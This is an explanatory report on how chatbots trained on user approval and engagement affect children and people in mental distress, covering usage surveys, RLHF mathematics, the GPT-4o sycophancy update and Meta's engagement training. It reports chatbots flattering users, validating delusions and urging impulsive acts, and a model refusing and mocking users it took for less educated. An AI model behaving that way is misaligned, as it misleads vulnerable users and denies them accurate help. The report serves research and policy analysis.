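# How chatbots built to please their users affect children and people in mental distress

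## Chatbots, vulnerable users and the kinds of evidence

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbots back to ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that picked key words out of what a person typed and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people used even ELIZA for emotional support, and Weizenbaum opposed using chatbots to treat mental disorders. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn the patterns of human writing from vast collections of text and compose a reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their makers then adjust the models, partly by training them to give answers that people rate highly. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, brought this technology to the general public in 2022.

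Companies offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for any task, and market companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or emotional support. These categories reflect how companies market chatbots more than how people use them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a 2025 survey of British teenagers in which 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred "companion". It also cites the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a companion chatbot.

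The features that make a chatbot feel like company are also found outside companion products. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists them: the program talks about its own states in the first person, names and mirrors the user's emotions, remembers earlier conversations and presents what it does as care. Developers of general-purpose chatbots now train for an appealing persona too. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots has no meaning for policy. That seems too strong, since the same commission cites a test in which companion chatbots handled adolescents' mental health emergencies far worse than general-purpose ones did. A product's purpose still affects how it behaves, even though it is a poor predictor of which chatbots people turn to for comfort.

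### How many people use chatbots, and for what

The fullest recent figures for the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026 and reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, including 4% who use them almost constantly. ChatGPT is the most widely used, at 44% of all adults, while roughly one in ten or fewer use Character.AI. One adult in ten turns to a chatbot for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 20% use chatbots for medical advice and 4% for companionship. Pew changed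 the wording of its questions in 2026, so comparisons with its earlier surveys are rough.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Of these, 64% use chatbots, about three in ten use them daily, and 12% have sought emotional support or advice from one. Only about half of parents think their teenager uses chatbots. Some children also start well before 13, the official minimum age for the most popular products. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds and 77% of teenagers had ever used one. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media.

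British figures for emotional use look much higher. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The gap between a third of Britons and a tenth of Americans probably reflects differences in the survey questions more than differences between the countries. The British survey counted companionship and social interaction as well as support. Its 33% also includes people who used AI this way only once in the year, so the weekly figure is a better guide to habitual use.

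The highest figures are shares of AI users rather than of all adults. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, whose publication Gawel (2026) reported in November 2026 in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, covers 584 adults who already use generative AI. In the preprint, 29.3% of them had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice, and the share rose to 47.0% among those in severe distress. Pew's tenth of all adults is about a fifth of those who use chatbots, so the two surveys are closer than they first appear. Diel and colleagues report a range of 24% to 48.7% in other surveys of users.

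Almost half of the severely distressed adults who use chatbots turn to them for help with their distress. Distress was also the main predictor of such use in the study, ahead of how anxiously people attach to others. The people whom a careless reply could hurt most are therefore over-represented among those asking for help, which complicates nearly every attempt to measure how chatbots affect them.

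### What vulnerability means

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than most people to be harmed by a particular chatbot behaviour. One person may be unaffected by flattery but harmed by a wrong answer about medication, while another may be the reverse. Xu and colleagues take this view from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who describes layers of vulnerability instead of labelling people as vulnerable. In her account, a person is vulnerable to something under certain conditions, and the layers can come and go.

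Some layers of vulnerability are lasting traits, such as age or a psychotic illness like schizophrenia. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions, which are fixed false beliefs, or hallucinations.) Other layers are passing states that may last a night or a few weeks, such as a suicidal crisis, a run of sleepless nights or the effects of a drug. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s in such a state, whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Others come from the person's situation, such as living alone or having no access to a doctor. One person can have several layers at once. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category's rules should apply.

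The sorting has practical consequences, because a company can learn a user's age at registration but not whether the user will later stop sleeping. Xu and colleagues conclude that lists of vulnerable groups fail as the sole trigger for protection because they never end, stigmatise people, and miss anyone who falls into trouble without belonging to a listed group. They make an exception for children. The danger they stress most for children is that a chatbot shapes what a child expects of relationships before the child can question it, and the conversation may show no sign of this, which leaves age as the only warning available.

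A definition this flexible could include everyone, so it helps to see who is not considered vulnerable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, defines vulnerability as a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy that makes a person easier to harm. Under its scoring guide, a diagnosis or a solitary life is not enough. The guide excludes, for example, someone who has managed type 1 diabetes for 15 years, an introvert who prefers to be alone, and a driver who still feels nervous on motorways three years after a crash. This test is less precise than the relational one because it considers a person's general capacity but not which behaviour the person faces. However, it guards against treating every hardship as vulnerability.

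People often confuse vulnerability with something else, a high rate of bad outcomes. Take some invented figures. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary adults harms themselves in a given year, against 50 in 1,000 people with severe depression. Now suppose that a certain chatbot behaviour raises the first figure to 2 and the second to 51. The depressed group still has far more self-harm, but the behaviour has added exactly one case per 1,000 in each group, and on that measure depression has not made anyone more vulnerable to it. If the second figure had gone from 50 to 60, it would have. In symbols, if a group's risk is r₀ without the behaviour and r₁ with it, vulnerability concerns the difference r₁ − r₀, while r₀ alone measures how badly off the group was to begin with. (The ratio r₁/r₀ can point the other way: a rise from 1 to 2 is a doubling, and a rise from 50 to 60 is only a fifth. For counting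 people harmed, the difference is the one to use.)

Chatbots may also behave differently towards vulnerable people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) presents conversations between many chatbots and simulated users with various mental health conditions and aims. The pattern of risk depended on the chatbot, the user's condition and the combination of the two, and each effect was greater than chance would explain. All the chatbots showed similar, lower risk with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but risk varied more between chatbots with other user profiles. A single safety score for each chatbot, averaged over all users, would hide these differences. Because the users were simulated, the results show how chatbots behave towards different kinds of user, but not how much a given reply would harm a real person.

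Any definition of a vulnerable user is hardest to apply to an adult with no psychiatric history who becomes ill after heavy chatbot use. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a highly capable 30-year-old software developer with no earlier psychiatric illness, no drug problem and no known psychosis in her family. She began confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months, her occasional use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the replies. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a woman who became delusional more quickly, after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use. She also had no history of psychosis, but she had several risk factors.

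A list of people with a known psychotic illness would have missed both women. Thinking of vulnerability as layers works better. The developer was caring for a two-year-old with recurrent infections, facing a return to a demanding job and feeling alone in her marriage, so her circumstances made her vulnerable before the illness began. Chronic sleep loss came later, caused partly by the late-night conversations. Xu and colleagues call this pathogenic vulnerability, meaning vulnerability that an attempt to help creates or worsens. On this account, people can start using a chatbot with no unusual vulnerability and become vulnerable as they use it.

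With hindsight, one can find a layer of vulnerability in almost anyone, and plenty of parents with small children and unhappy marriages talk to chatbots at night without losing touch with reality. If falling ill proves that someone was vulnerable, the claim that chatbots harm vulnerable people becomes true by definition. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to name the risk factor before they look at outcomes, then check whether the same chatbot behaviour does more damage among people who have it. A single case can't show this, but the developer's history makes sleep loss and isolation good candidates for such a test.

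### What each kind of evidence can show

The research is recent and uneven. Diel and colleagues screened 3,137 articles and kept 119 on mental health harms. Of these, 32 were general conceptual pieces with no original data, and only seven dealt mainly with psychosis.

Case reports, in which clinicians describe a patient, give the order of events and sometimes the actual messages. They can show that something happens and often suggest how, but they cannot show how common it is, because doctors write up striking patients and nobody counts the users who stayed well. Recovery is also hard to interpret. The software developer improved after a combination of antipsychotic medication, restored sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot, so her improvement does not show that the chatbot was the cause.

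Court filings can reveal private chat logs and company documents that few researchers could obtain. By November 2025, according to JCOTS, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. However, a complaint gives one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose the excerpts. The claims remain allegations until a court has tested them, and even a verdict decides only who is legally liable for one death, not how chatbots affect people in general.

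Only users' own reports can show directly how the experience felt. JCOTS describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that extended chatbot use had severely harmed them. Despite the volume of text, the sample is very small, and everyone in it had already concluded that the chatbot was to blame. Satisfied users who praise a product in an online forum are also self-selected. Self-reports also depend on when they are collected. The software developer felt better and better understood in her first months of use, so a questionnaire at that point would have recorded a benefit.

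Clinical records cover every patient of a hospital or health service, including the unremarkable ones, so they are less skewed toward dramatic cases. Researchers can search the notes for mentions of chatbots and count them. The count depends on whether a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer, and it leaves out people who never sought care. It also gives a share of patients, when for most purposes researchers need a share of chatbot users.

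Surveys taken at a single point in time can reach a representative sample and are the right tool for the usage figures above, but they are weak evidence about causes. Suppose a survey finds that adults who talk to a chatbot every night are more depressed than others. The chatbot may have made them depressed, or they may have turned to it because they were already depressed (reverse causation). A third factor may also have caused both (confounding), such as a divorce that left them depressed and short of company in the evenings. The survey results would look the same in all three cases. If 47.0% of severely distressed users seek support from AI, against 29.3% of users overall, then those who seek it will look worse off in any such survey even if chatbots have no effect. Treuer and Incze raise the same possibility for psychosis, where heavy use may be an early sign of the illness.

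Longitudinal surveys ask the same people the same questions at intervals, so they can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. If loneliness in January predicts chatbot use in June, but use in January does not predict loneliness in June, then loneliness leading to use is a better explanation than use leading to loneliness. Events between surveys, such as a divorce in March, can still distort the results. So can people dropping out, particularly if those who do badly are the ones who leave. The chatbot also changes during the study. JCOTS points out that the same chatbot can behave very differently in 2022 and 2024.

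Randomised trials deal with confounding directly by assigning people to chatbots at random. The groups are then alike on average in their distress, their marriages and everything else, so a difference at the end comes from the chatbot or from chance. Trials are poor at detecting rare harms, however. JCOTS describes a trial that assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot interaction. If a trial of that size had two equal groups and measured an outcome that normally affects 1 person in 1,000, one would expect one or two cases in the comparison group and three in the other even if the chatbot doubled the risk. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Trials can detect shifts in mood, loneliness or trust, but they will provide almost no evidence about suicide or psychosis, especially because researchers have ethical reasons to exclude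 the people at highest risk.

The benefits may also be short-lived. In one study that JCOTS cites, chatbots built for treatment had eased depression and anxiety after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. Diel and colleagues point out that reviews finding benefits mostly cover purpose-built tools or supervised use under a research protocol, while most of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Because the two sets of evidence cover different kinds of use, neither cancels the other.

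In a simulated-user test, researchers or another model play a user and record how the chatbot responds. Nobody is at risk, so the script can include a suicide plan or a growing delusion, and researchers can quickly run the same script on many chatbots. These tests are the best way to compare chatbots and to catch a bad reply before a real person receives it. But they don't show whether a bad reply would change what a real person does, and a simulated user may write more plainly, or give up sooner, than someone in distress.

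Only the companies can see real conversations across the whole user base, how long people stay and whether they come back. In principle, their usage data could show a user's messages growing longer and stranger over several weeks. But the data don't include what happens outside the chat, such as a hospital admission or a friend stepping in. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, but it classified them with its own software, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has verified the figure. JCOTS uses the term "information asymmetry" for the wider problem that companies guard their data and test results, while public researchers have to gather their own, slowly and often indirectly.

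Companies also employ or pay some of the researchers. Anat Shoshani, a professor at Reichman University in Israel whose work appears in PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which offers a chatbot for mental health support. *Situating Vulnerability* has six authors, one of whom works at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Such ties are a reason to look harder at which outcomes the researchers chose to measure, and to give a result more weight once a team without such ties has repeated it. They don't make a finding wrong, and people who build these systems often know them best.

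Psychiatrists at UCSF hope that patients' chat logs will help to explain how cases of psychosis develop. These logs are better evidence than memory or news reports. To learn which exchanges were dangerous, researchers would also need logs from similar people who talked to the same chatbot just as much and stayed well, but the chatbot companies hold those logs.

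## How training on user approval shapes a chatbot

Chatbot companies use people's conversations with their chatbots, and the ratings users leave, to train the next version. The aim, roughly, is to satisfy users' preferences, but "preference" can mean at least four things: what users rate highly now, what keeps them coming back, what they would endorse on reflection, and what is good for them.

Suppose a woman whose husband has just left her pastes a long, furious message to him into a chatbot at one in the morning and asks whether to send it. If the chatbot calls the message brave and honest, she gives the reply a thumbs-up. If it offers to go through his old texts with her the next night, she may not rate the reply, but she comes back that evening and most evenings after. Six months later, when two lawyers are quoting from the message, she wishes the chatbot had told her to wait until morning.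 Perhaps a doctor's appointment about her insomnia would have done her the most good, though she thought it pointless then and still does.

People's considered judgement is usually a fair guide to what is good for them, but some illnesses make it unreliable. A person with anorexia may defend a dangerous diet calmly and for years, and a person with a fixed delusion reasons from a false premise. Still, training only on the company's idea of welfare has its own problems, because owning the chatbot is not enough to justify overriding an adult's considered judgement for their own good.

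Companies get ratings within seconds and see return visits within a day. They would have to ask users months later to learn what they think on reflection, and would need facts that may never enter the chat to learn how they are doing. So companies mostly train on ratings and watch return visits, even if they would like to know more.

### From ratings to a trained model

Preference training starts with a language model that can already write and has usually learned to imitate good answers by people or other models. The model could give many replies to any message, some more probable than others, and preference training changes those probabilities.

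The makers begin by collecting judgements of the chatbot's replies. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The rater may be a paid annotator with written guidelines or a user of the product. Products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single replies, which cost almost nothing and come from the person who asked the question.

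People can't rate every reply that training generates, so the makers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It assigns each reply a number, the reward. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards fixes how often raters should choose reply A over reply B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, users should be equally likely to prefer either one, but if response A's reward is 0.5 higher, they should prefer A about 62% of the time. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the reward model can instead estimate the chance that a user clicks thumbs-up.

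In the next step, optimisation, the chatbot writes replies to a large stock of messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for straying from the starting model limits how much the chatbot changes. Companies usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the things the company considers, and the weight given to each shapes the finished chatbot. Best-of-N is a shortcut in which the system generates N replies, scores them all and shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

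### Why agreement grows

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Agreeing with someone who is right or comforting someone who is sad is not sycophancy. Some researchers also include excessive praise for a user's work and uncritical approval of a user's conduct. A narrower measure, how often a model agrees with a user when the user's belief is false, is easier to analyse mathematically.

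It isn't obvious that preference training should raise this figure, since raters presumably like correct answers too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. If optimisation reaches its ideal end point, the trained model produces each reply with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(β × reward)

β (beta) is how strongly training favours high reward relative to the penalty for straying from the original model. Replies with an above-average weight, exp(β × reward), become more likely, and those with a below-average weight become less likely. Agreement with a false belief therefore grows exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

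Suppose the starting model agrees with some false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that agreeing replies get a reward of 1.0 and corrections 0.5. At β = 1, the weights are 0.3 × e¹ ≈ 0.815 for agreement and 0.7 × e^0.5 ≈ 1.154 for correction, so agreement rises to 0.815 / (0.815 + 1.154), or about 41%. At β = 4, the weights are about 16.4 and 5.2, and agreement reaches 76%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters chose the agreeing reply only 62% of the time, yet at β = 4 this mild preference is enough to make a model that usually corrected the user usually agree.

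The same formula gives quite different results from other starting points:

| Agreement before training | Reply that scores 0.5 higher | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreeing | 41% | 76% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | Correcting | 21% | 5% |

If a model almost never agrees with users who are wrong, optimisation has little of that agreement to amplify. Where raters prefer responses that correct the user, the same optimisation makes the model less sycophantic, so the problem starts with the ratings and optimisation makes it worse.

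In practice, rewards vary within each group of replies, which complicates the prediction. Because the weights are exponential, strong optimisation can favour corrections over agreement if a few corrections have very high rewards, even when agreeing replies score better on average. Agreeing replies can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Average reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, so a few agreeing replies that lose almost every time can outweigh many narrow wins.

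Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would lean towards agreement. A supportive reply may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the message and rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. The AI researcher John Schulman suspects the same, in a remark quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025). A user who rates replies about his own delusion would be the extreme case, because he would be judging the replies with the same disturbed judgement that led to the belief.

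Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a wrong guess by the user or had the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a share that was similar across three reward models of very different sizes.

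They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic replies more often on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less often on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

So the mechanism operates in real models, though the 30–40% figure should be treated with caution. The instructions to agree may also have made the responses more encouraging, and the reward models' scores may reflect that style. The prompts were mostly quiz questions with known answers, and the reward models were small by commercial standards. The experiment did not measure how often rewards favour agreement when someone writes about a marriage or a plan to stop taking medication. One could guess that the rate is higher there, since kindness counts for more and errors are harder to see.

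Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = (1/β) × log(average exp(β × reward) for agreeing replies / the same average for correcting replies)

or zero if that comes out negative. In the worked example it is 0.5 at any β, exactly the unfair lead, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty prevents amplification but leaves the original 30% alone. They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Papadatos and Freedman did reduce sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score under best-of-N.

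It is hard to detect when a chatbot is agreeing with a user, and to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Quiz questions have known answers, but if a user writes that her sister has always resented her, nobody at the company knows whether that is true. The chatbot can also endorse the belief without saying so, by asking what else the sister has done.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI released an update to it over two days, 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

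The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases the memory feature also made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

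OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The explanation fits the mathematics well, but it is still unclear how much of the problem the thumbs data caused.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated tests of ability and behaviour gave good results. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, a method called A/B testing, and the results suggested that users liked it. However, some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model to get a feel for it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about changes in tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, which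 it later called the wrong decision.

Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already said that the assistant exists to help users and not to flatter them.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring training closer to what users endorse on reflection, but not necessarily to what is good for them, since a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

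In the fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. It would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI admitted it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said this would become a larger part of its safety work.

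Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that includes details missing from OpenAI's account. Engineers had made many candidate versions. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, in A/B tests and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going.

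They also report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI called this version more balanced, which is true only in comparison with HH. It stayed in use after the public had stopped paying attention.

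The A/B testers liked HH, but within two days users were mocking it online. The people who complained may not have been typical users. People may also enjoy flattery in a single reply but find it annoying by the twentieth, in which case ratings of single replies would miss the problem. OpenAI has not published data that would show which explanation is right.

### Training and selecting for engagement

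Engagement means how much and how often people use a product. A company can train a chatbot directly on engagement, or train it on something else and release whichever version people use most.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, published an early account of training a chatbot directly on user behavior. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on automatic signals from users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

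The most detailed disclosure so far is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement, measured by breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much use comes from those who use them at all). Paid annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, used it to train each new version, and then tested that version on the public for a week.

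Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta assigned users to the old or new version at random, so the rises can be attributed to the new models. The comparisons lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether the rises last.

Meta's team also studied user signals, such as a thumbs-up or whether the person writes again within ten minutes, but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks or good night, and Nie and colleagues found that training on those clicks reproduced the sycophancy problem that OpenAI had reported. Meta's team kept two of the signals, but only to help choose which replies to use as training examples.

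The team optimised version 12 too far for predicted reward, even by the company's own standard. The reward model scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of user messages, an unusually high figure, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Afterwards the team aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

Meta screened characters, messages and replies for safety throughout. Nie and colleagues track measures including false refusals, preachy tone, emoji and positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% of replies to 60%. None of these measures shows whether users slept worse, felt less lonely or saw their friends less. The work therefore gives strong evidence that companies can successfully train chatbots for engagement, but almost no evidence about how this affects people.

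The evidence about OpenAI concerns selection more than training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team. OpenAI says return visits show that people find the chatbot useful, and it describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Lambert, who writes about training methods, calls the GPT-4o update a training and evaluation error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook people. He says the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies barely think about retention.

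Both accounts could be true. Releasing the candidate that brings back the most users is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Even if the engineers who made the candidates cared only about coding and science, the released model will tend to have whatever traits bring people back. Averaging rewards or return rates over all users also hides which users are giving the approval, which leaves room for a model to behave worse towards the few who are most susceptible.

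Later reporting suggests the commercial pressure grew. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a push for more engagement even if it means more sycophancy. The quoted words don't establish that, because a company could use the same signals to find and remove replies that people come to regret.

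### From commercial incentive to harmful design

Critics often move quickly from the business model to the conclusion that chatbots are harmful by design. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. A chatbot company gains when people use its product more.
2. It therefore trains or selects its chatbots for use.
3. Agreement, flattery and shows of affection increase use.
4. These behaviours harm some users.
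5. The company does not correct the harm, because it gains more than it loses.

More use does not always bring in more money. Every reply uses computing power, as Lambert notes, so a company may lose money on a subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks for hours. Companies have a clearer incentive to increase the number of people who return, because investors watch that number, and advertising would make long conversations profitable too. Chai and Meta indisputably act on the incentive, as their published methods show, and there is strong evidence that OpenAI did so when choosing among finished versions of its chatbot.

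It is less certain that sycophancy itself increases use. HH brought people back more often, but it also differed from the old model in memory and data. ChatGPT's growth slowed after OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, and The Information reports that growth picked up again with two warmer successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected, and the successors were better at office work. In Meta's tests, letting characters send pictures also raised engagement, with no flattery involved. Warmth probably does bring some people back. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of GPT-4o's admirers who begged Altman not to shut it down. One wrote that only this model had made them feel loved.

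To find out whether sycophancy harms users, researchers have to study how it affects their judgement, moods and illnesses. Studying how companies train chatbots can't settle the question.

The usual reply to the last premise is that harm also costs companies money, through lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, and that they have trained against it. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, and with GPT-5 it accepted that some customers found the chatbot cold. It also estimates that later training made replies that fall short of its standards 65% to 80% less common in conversations touching on mental health. Independent clinicians graded some of the replies on which it based its finding of improvement. This is real progress, but the estimate is a relative reduction, judged by standards OpenAI wrote itself, and it does not measure how many people came to harm.

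The reply is weaker where harm is slow or hard to see. A company can see a fall in daily users the next morning. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had no comparable measure of harm. Irritated customers posting jokes forced OpenAI to withdraw HH, but someone who feels that a chatbot finally understands her has no reason to complain, and lawsuits come months after a death.

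The evidence suggests that companies optimised for approval and return visits, which they could measure, and corrected for harm late, after outsiders or their own staff had pointed it out. "Harmful by design" claims too much if it means that companies intended the harm. What they do next depends on how they weigh approval against harm. When customers complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI let them choose a friendlier style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. That suits people who know what they want from it, but it also leaves the setting to whatever users prefer at that moment, including the woman with the furious message at one in the morning.

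## False information and one-sided advice

Suppose a man who has taken an antidepressant for two years feels well and asks a chatbot whether he can stop that day. The chatbot could mislead him in three ways. It might give him the same wrong answer it would give anyone, that stopping causes no withdrawal symptoms. It might give him a wrong answer because he wrote that he was sure it would be fine, even though it would have answered a neutral question correctly. Or it might truthfully tell him that many people come off the drug and that its side effects can be unpleasant, but leave out the risk of relapse and the usual advice to reduce the dose slowly.

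Testers can find plain errors by checking a chatbot's answers against an answer key. To find errors the chatbot makes by agreeing with the user, they need to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. Neither check finds an omission, because no sentence in the reply is false. Only someone who knows what a good doctor would have added will notice what is missing.

Each of these failures probably harms vulnerable users more than others. A plain error does more damage to someone who can't check it because they lack schooling, a doctor or anyone else awake to ask. Agreement is riskier for someone whose illness distorts their beliefs. Omission matters most when the chatbot is the only adviser, since a friend or a pharmacist would often supply what it left out. These are expectations more than findings, because most experiments so far have recruited ordinary adults or tested models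 without users.

### Errors for everyone, and errors that depend on who asks

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots correctly answered 88.1% of factual questions about emerging news over 14 days. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about one in 22 questions, and GPT-5 on about one in 7. Newer models probably do better, but errors remain a problem because users have less reason to check the answers of a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time than those of one that is wrong 30% of the time.

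Accuracy may also depend on who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of MIT tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They placed a short biography of the supposed user before each multiple-choice question and compared the model's answers with those it gave without one. One set of 817 questions targeted common misconceptions, and another of 1,000 came from science exams.

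On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy fell furthest for users who were both. It fell less on the science questions, where GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance.

Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. It withheld information on topics including drugs and female health from some of them. Reading the refusals, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

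Few people introduce themselves this way, and the researchers concede that their invented biographies lean towards caricature. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations do accumulate this sort of information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) published the work in conference proceedings in March, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment shows that a model can give worse answers to people who appear less educated, but the extent to which current chatbots do this with real users is unknown.

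### Warmth and accuracy

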